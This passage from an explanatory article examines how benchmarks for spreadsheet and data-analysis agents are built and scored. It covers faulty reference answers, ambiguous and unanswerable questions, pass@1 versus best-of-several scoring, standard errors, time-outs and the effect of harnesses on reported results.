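People still dispute some of the verified tasks. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reviews the 30 tasks that the company's agent failed. One asks for a win rate as a whole-number percentage and also with two decimals. Another asks the agent to delete blank rows without saying whether a row counts as blank if only column A is empty. The company called 19 of the 30 failures debatable and proposed 21 corrections, of which the SpreadsheetBench team accepted four. Because the company has an interest in calling its failures debatable, the four accepted corrections are better evidence of how many tasks are faulty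 than its own count of 19. Four tasks are worth one percentage point, and the leading agent was only 1.75 points ahead.

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner measure of how corrections affect scores because it tests the same agent and model before and after. The benchmark asks agents to load data from several sources and reshape it into tables. After the corrections, the agent's success rate at reshaping rose from 22.7% to 32.5%. Benchmark errors caused a third of the original 660 column mismatches, and agent errors caused the rest.

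They examined only the columns where the agent's answer had been marked wrong, so they could find faulty references that caused correct answers to be rejected, but not those that caused wrong answers to be accepted. Jin and Zhu corrected every fault they found in their sample, whether or not a system had passed the question, and four of their 16 systems scored lower as a result.

### Questions with more than one defensible answer

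If the ten-store sheet also had a column of returned goods totaling 50, "total sales" could mean 1,000 or 950. Exact match would mark a careful agent wrong if it chose a different reading from the reference answer. A 5% tolerance would accept 950 when the reference answer is 1,000, but only because the returns are small.

Several questions in the BIRD audits can be read in more than one way. One asks which school district has the highest average reading score. The reference query picks the district of the single school with the highest average, but the question could equally mean the average across all of a district's schools.

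Another question asks how many posts users created on a certain day. Two tables record the creation dates of the same posts but have different numbers of rows, so the answer depends on which table the query uses. In GDP.xlsx, choosing between conflicting sources is part of the test. This is fair if the workbook or ordinary professional knowledge shows which source to trust. Otherwise, the agent can only guess, and a good reply would point out the conflict.

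A reference answer can be incomplete when a question is worded as if it has one answer but several results tie. One BIRD question asks for the accounts of the oldest female clients with the lowest average salary. Several accounts qualify, but the reference query ends with LIMIT 1, which returns only the first. If stores I and J had each sold 40, a reference made the same way would name only one of them as the store with the lowest sales, and the complete answer, "I and J", would be marked wrong.

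*Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025) argues that some ambiguity is normal in requests about data, because people can't realistically specify every detail of an analysis. On that view, a benchmark that removes all ambiguity tests something easier than real work.

### Rewording the question, accepting several answers, or solving it again

The most direct remedy for an ambiguous question is to reword it. One BIRD question asked which driver had "the slowest time in the 3rd lap" of the French Grand Prix, without saying which year's race or whether to give a name or a number. Jin and Zhu rewrote it to cover every year and ask for the driver's ID. They also added a row to the database, because a query that wrongly sorted the lap times as text had returned the right answer by luck.

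*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025), whose questions come from the payments company Adyen, attaches instructions to each question, such as how many decimals to give. Instructions about format prevent unfair failures without making the analysis easier. They don't define an ambiguous term such as "sales", and an instruction that did would do part of the agent's analysis.

Zanoli and colleagues left ambiguous column descriptions in their corrected benchmark because agents have to cope with uncertainty in practice. But an agent that chooses a reasonable reading other than the one used for the reference answer still fails, so part of its score depends on luck. Ma, Shankar and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only questions with one fixed answer, and they acknowledge that this rules out open-ended analysis.

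A benchmark can instead accept several answers. A rubric for the ten-store sheet could require that the reply "gives 1,000, or gives 950 and says that this excludes returns". Without the requirement to mention returns, an agent could get 950 through an unrelated mistake and pass.

Benchmark makers have to think of the acceptable answers in advance, and a cell-by-cell comparison usually allows only one. One *SpreadsheetBench 2* debugging task has the agent replace typed-in values with formulas where appropriate. One agent replaced a typed 0.053 with a link to a cell that holds the same value. The benchmark's program counted the link among 46 unwanted changes that caused the agent to fail the task. Hasanbeig and colleagues scored the workbook with a rubric that accepts equivalent links, and it got full marks.

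Solving a task again can show whether the question or its reference answer needs attention, though it doesn't guarantee that either is right. *SpreadsheetBench 2* had reviewers solve the tasks themselves, and BIRD used independent annotators followed by expert review. Models can also do this cheaply. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), which generates science questions, a model makes three attempts without seeing the reference, and a judge then decides whether the question and data support a single answer. This separates ambiguous questions from ones the model got wrong.

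The SALUS program compares reference queries with the answers of four models from different families. If each model were right 65% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be wrong only 1.5% of the time (0.35⁴). If all four agree on an answer that differs from the reference, that is therefore good evidence that the reference is wrong. On 298 questions that people had already checked, SALUS flagged 154 of the 166 faulty ones and wrongly flagged 15 of the 132 sound ones. Running it on all 1,534 BIRD development questions would cost about $51.

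The weak point of this method is that it assumes the models make mistakes independently. SALUS caught only four of the seven cases with inconsistent data, because all four models were querying the same flawed tables. If all four double-counted the ten-store total in the same way, a correct reference would look wrong. A person should therefore go back to the data to decide each flagged case, rather than simply adopting the models' answer.

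When a question is ambiguous in ordinary work, an agent could ask what the person meant. *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026) lets systems ask for clarification on its 25,105 questions about tables, about 80% of which are deliberately vague. GDP.xlsx agents can't contact a human, so the best they can do is choose an interpretation and state it. A rubric can give credit for stating the interpretation, but a program that looks only for a number can't.

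### Questions the file can't answer

In 14 of the 70 GDP.xlsx tasks, part of the request has no answer in the file or contains a wrong figure. Garre and colleagues score these with the same kind of yes-or-no criteria as the other tasks. In the data dictionary task, the reply must report that the arthritis field is missing and also give the codes that do exist, so an agent that refused the whole request would fail. Where the request contains a wrong figure, a criterion can require that the agent not confirm it.

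An agent can also be wrong about what is missing, as GPT 6 Astra was in the certification tracker task. A benchmark with only unanswerable questions would miss this error and give full marks to an agent that refused every question. The benchmark also needs similar-looking answerable questions, and it should report results for the two groups separately.

*AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer when they should, separates questions whose source lacks a needed detail, questions that rest on a false statement, and questions whose intent is unclear. Models may handle the first kind much better than the second. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gives an example using a passage that doesn't include the number of settlements the Normans controlled. When asked for the number, a model responds that it isn't in the passage. When told that the Normans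 controlled 12 settlements of 400 people each and asked for the total population, it answers 4,800.

On school maths problems, the four models Madiraju tested were 8 to 30 points less likely to flag an unsupported statement when they could use it in a calculation. The models were small, and nobody had told them to question what the user said. Madiraju acknowledges that an agent might reasonably treat such a statement as information from the user.

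A question that contains a false figure is a fairer test if the workbook contradicts the figure than if it doesn't mention it. Suppose someone asks, "The North sold 800, so what share of total sales was that?" In the ten-store sheet the North sold 710, so the correct share is 71%, but an agent that accepts the 800 will say 80%. A rubric could require the reply to correct the 800 to 710 and give 71%, and could forbid it from giving 80% as the answer. A reply that says only that the North didn't sell 800 would still fail, because the sheet has the data needed to work out the right share.

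## What does a benchmark's overall score measure?

A benchmark's overall score is the average of the scores given to many individual answers. Before comparing two overall scores, a reader needs to know what went into each average and how much of the difference could be due to chance.

### From verdicts to pass@1

The main score on GDP.xlsx is pass@1, the share of single attempts that pass, averaged over tasks. Each model tried every task five times, with all-or-nothing scoring. Garre and colleagues worked out the share of passing attempts for each task and averaged the 70 shares:

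pass@1 = (1/70) × Σ (passing attempts on task i / scored attempts on task i)

If a benchmark had three tasks, and an agent passed all five attempts at the first, two of five at the second and none of five at the third, its pass rates would be 100%, 40% and 0%, and its score would be their average, 47%.

Surge AI plans to add new models as they come out. These were the scores at launch in September 2026:

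| Configuration | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.1% |
| Median of all 20 | 19.3% |

No other configuration (a model with a particular reasoning setting) scored above 25%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model from the same company.

A score of 38.3% is the chance that one attempt at a randomly chosen task passes. An agent that always solves 27 of the 70 tasks and never solves the rest would get about the same score as one that solves each task in about two of every five attempts. The first agent would be more useful, because people could learn which tasks to give it.

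The average also depends on the mix of tasks. GDP.xlsx has ten manufacturing tasks and two engineering tasks, so manufacturing counts five times as much as engineering. On *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.9% overall, but it would have scored 40.3% if the four task types had counted equally. Yang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro came second overall on AIDABench but fourth on question answering.

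### How much of a lead could be chance

The standard error estimates how much a GDP.xlsx score would typically change with a different 70 tasks. For a score p, it is at most

√(p(1 − p) / 70)

For Gemini 4 Argon, this gives √(0.383 × 0.617 / 70), or 5.8 points. With the usual rough margin of two standard errors either way, the agent's score on other tasks of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 50%. The standard error reaches this maximum if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the others, and is smaller if many tasks have pass rates in between.

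Claude Opus 5.5 has a standard error of at most 5.5 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is

√(5.8² + 5.5²) ≈ 8.0

The gap is also 8.0 points, or one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Claude Sonnet 5.5 by only 1.2 points, about four attempts out of 350.

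A lead of a given size is stronger evidence of a real difference between models when the benchmark has more tasks. On *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.2 by 8.1 points over 321 tasks, which is about 2.2 standard errors. The paper gives no error bars, citing the cost of running the models, but this standard error can be calculated from the published scores alone.

Repeating the same 70 tasks more often helps less than adding new ones, because it reduces only the random variation between attempts at the same task. With five attempts per task, this variation adds at most 2.6 points of standard error to Gemini 4 Argon's score. Counting only this variation, its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is a little more than two standard errors. Gemini 4 Argon was therefore probably better on these 70 tasks, but there is less evidence that it would be better on others.

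The models all faced the same tasks, so their scores aren't independent, and comparing them task by task could give a clearer answer. Suppose, for simplicity, that each model gets the same result every time it attempts a given task, and that the leader passes 27 tasks and the runner-up 21. The uncertainty in the difference between their scores then depends on how many tasks both pass.

| Both pass | Only the leader passes | Only the runner-up passes | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
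|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 | 13 | 8.0 points | 1.1 |
| 15 | 12 | 6 | 6.0 points | 1.4 |
| 21 | 6 | 0 | 3.3 points | 2.6 |

The gap is 8.6 points in every row, but it is much stronger evidence that the leader is better when the leader solves everything the runner-up solves. The GDP.xlsx paper gives only overall scores, so readers can't check whether this is the case.

The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, which isn't true of FinSheet-Bench. Ravnik and colleagues asked each model about 500 questions, and the top four models scored between 80.2% and 82.4%. The formula gives the best one a standard error of 1.7 points. But the questions cover 24 files made from eight originals, and a model that misreads a file's layout may get many of its questions wrong. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, and the scores don't reliably rank the top four.

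Some leaderboards publish a margin with each score. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which test professional work more broadly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% ± 4.7 on the agent tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% ± 4.9. The margins overlap, so the order of the two is uncertain.

### One attempt or the best of several

Shortcut reports that its agent averaged 86% on SpreadsheetBench Verified over four runs, which scored 85.3%, 84.8%, 85.1% and 88.4%. The best and worst runs differ by 3.6 points, or about 14 tasks, although the agent and the tasks were the same. Reporting only the best run would have raised the agent's score by more than two points.

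Shortcut's 98.2% is a best-of-four score, often written pass@4, which counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is right. But a person with four different answers doesn't know which one is right. Suppose an agent answers the ten-store question four times, with totals of 2,020, 1,020, 1,000 and 1,020. Its pass@1 is 25% and its best-of-four score is 100%, but someone who chose the most common answer, 1,020, would be wrong.

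A best-of-several score is more relevant when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, which is often not so in spreadsheet work.

Someone who relies on an agent every week may care most about how many tasks it solves every time. Shortcut doesn't report this, but we can work out a range from its other figures. An average of 86% over 1,600 attempts means about 226 failures. About 29 of them come from the seven or so tasks that the agent never solved. The other 197 come from tasks that it solved at least once. Each of these tasks has one to three failures, so there are between 66 and 197 of them. The agent therefore solved between 49% and 82% of all tasks on all four attempts.

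Extra attempts don't help all agents equally. Yang and colleagues report both pass@1 and the best of three attempts. These are the results for their question-answering tasks:

| Model | pass@1 | Best of three | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6% | 72.1% | 3.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.6% | 71.2% | 6.6 points |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 46.9% | 62.8% | 15.9 points |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over Kimi K2 Turbo shrinks from about 22 points to nine when each agent is scored on its best of three tries. An inconsistent agent has more to gain from extra tries, so this scoring makes it look closer to a reliable one.

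Two pass@1 scores can also differ in how many attempts they average. The GDP.xlsx scores average up to five attempts per task, while those in AIDABench's main table come from a single run. Both estimate how often a single attempt succeeds, but a score from one run is noisier. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 66.4% on question answering in the single run and 62.6% when Yang and colleagues averaged three runs. They tested changes to their setup using three-run averages instead of the best of three, because taking the best amplifies random variation.

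### Attempts that never finish

In GDP.xlsx, Garre and colleagues leave out attempts that end in an error, including failures at the company that hosts the model and attempts that run past the 60-minute limit. Attempts that reach the 200-turn limit, or that the harness stops because the agent is stuck, count as empty replies and fail.

If an agent passes two of its five attempts at a task, fails one and runs out of time on the other two, its GDP.xlsx score for that task is 2/3, or 67%, because the benchmark excludes time-outs. If time-outs counted as failures, the score would be 40%.

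Leaving out provider failures is fair, because they don't reflect the model's ability. Time-outs are harder to judge, because a busy provider can slow a model down, but someone who waits an hour and gets no answer would call that a failure. Leaving them out also favors an agent that spends too long on hard tasks over one that gives a wrong answer in ten minutes. Garre and colleagues don't say how many attempts they left out. If 5% of a model's attempts had timed out, spread evenly over the tasks, counting them as failures would lower a score of 38.3% to 36.4%.

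Six of the 24 files in FinSheet-Bench were too long for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model correctly answered 124 of the 369 questions it could process, or 33.6%. Ravnik and colleagues also counted the other 132 questions as errors, which gives 124 out of 501, or 24.8%.

The 24.8% is the better guide for someone who needs answers about all the files. The 33.6% better measures how well the model reads a sheet that fits, although it leaves out the longest files, which tend to be harder. The choice also affects how much progress there seems to have been. Ravnik and colleagues describe the rise from 24.8% to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82.4% as a 3.3-fold improvement, but measured from 33.6% it is about 2.5-fold.

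A strict limit on turns can make a score partly a measure of speed. AIDABench allows 20 rounds of running code. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed roughly 15% of its question-answering tasks by exceeding this limit, which accounts for 37.8% of its failures on those tasks. Some of those runs might have succeeded with more rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures were mostly calculation errors, so a higher limit would probably have helped it less.

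### The same model in different harnesses

A model's score also depends on the harness. *SpreadsheetBench 2* tested this by running one model, GLM-5, in four harnesses on the same 50 tasks:

| Harness | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| The benchmark team's own | 15.45% |
| Claude Code | 14.20% |
| Kilo Code | 8.66% |
| Cline | 8.66% |

The team's harness has a tool for viewing sheets with both formulas and their results, while the other three are general coding agents. The share of target cells that GLM-5 got right varied by only about four points across the four harnesses, so with the weaker harnesses it still made mostly plausible edits but completed fewer workbooks without an error.

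The gap between 15.45% and 8.66% is large in relative terms, but on 50 tasks it is only three or four workbooks, or about one standard error if the runs are treated as independent. These are also editing tasks, so the result may not apply to question answering.

AIDABench has better evidence on question answering. Its harness normally gives the model a short summary of the spreadsheet. Yang and colleagues tested the benchmark with and without the summary, averaging three runs of each.

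| Model | Question answering with the summary | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 62.6% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 51.5% | 41.5% |

The small Qwen model lost ten points without the summary, while Gemini 3 Pro gained two. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro fell from about six points to less than one. With only about 226 question-answering tasks, changes of two or three points could be partly chance, but Qwen's drop is too large for that.

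The same harness can help one model more than another. Testing every model in one harness, as GDP.xlsx does, shows how they compare in that harness. If a company tests its own agent, the score is for the model and harness together, and it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What a report should state

The name of a benchmark isn't enough to identify what a score measures. These four figures all come from versions of SpreadsheetBench:

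| Score | Source | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.48% | Top score on the leaderboard run by Ma and colleagues | Original 912 | pass@1 |
| 86% | Shortcut's agent | Verified 400 | Average of four |
| 92.5% | GPT for Work's agent | Verified 400 | One |
| 98.2% | Shortcut's agent | Verified 400 | Best of four |

The fairest comparison between the two companies' agents is 92.5% against 86%. Someone who saw only the 98.2% would conclude that the other agent did better. Neither company's figure can be compared with the 70.48%, which came from a different task set.

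For two scores to be comparable, each report should state:

- the version of the benchmark, the number of tasks, and whether the makers kept only questions that models had failed
- the scoring rule, including any tolerance and whether an answer must be completely correct
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is their average or the best of them
- how many attempts didn't finish, for what reason, and how they counted
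- the model's exact version and reasoning setting, and the harness with its tools and limits
- the standard error, and how it was calculated

A benchmark's report should give the result of every attempt at every task. The results can use anonymous task numbers, so a benchmark can publish them and still keep its questions private. Readers could then compare two models task by task, count time-outs as failures if they prefer, and see how many tasks an agent solves every time.
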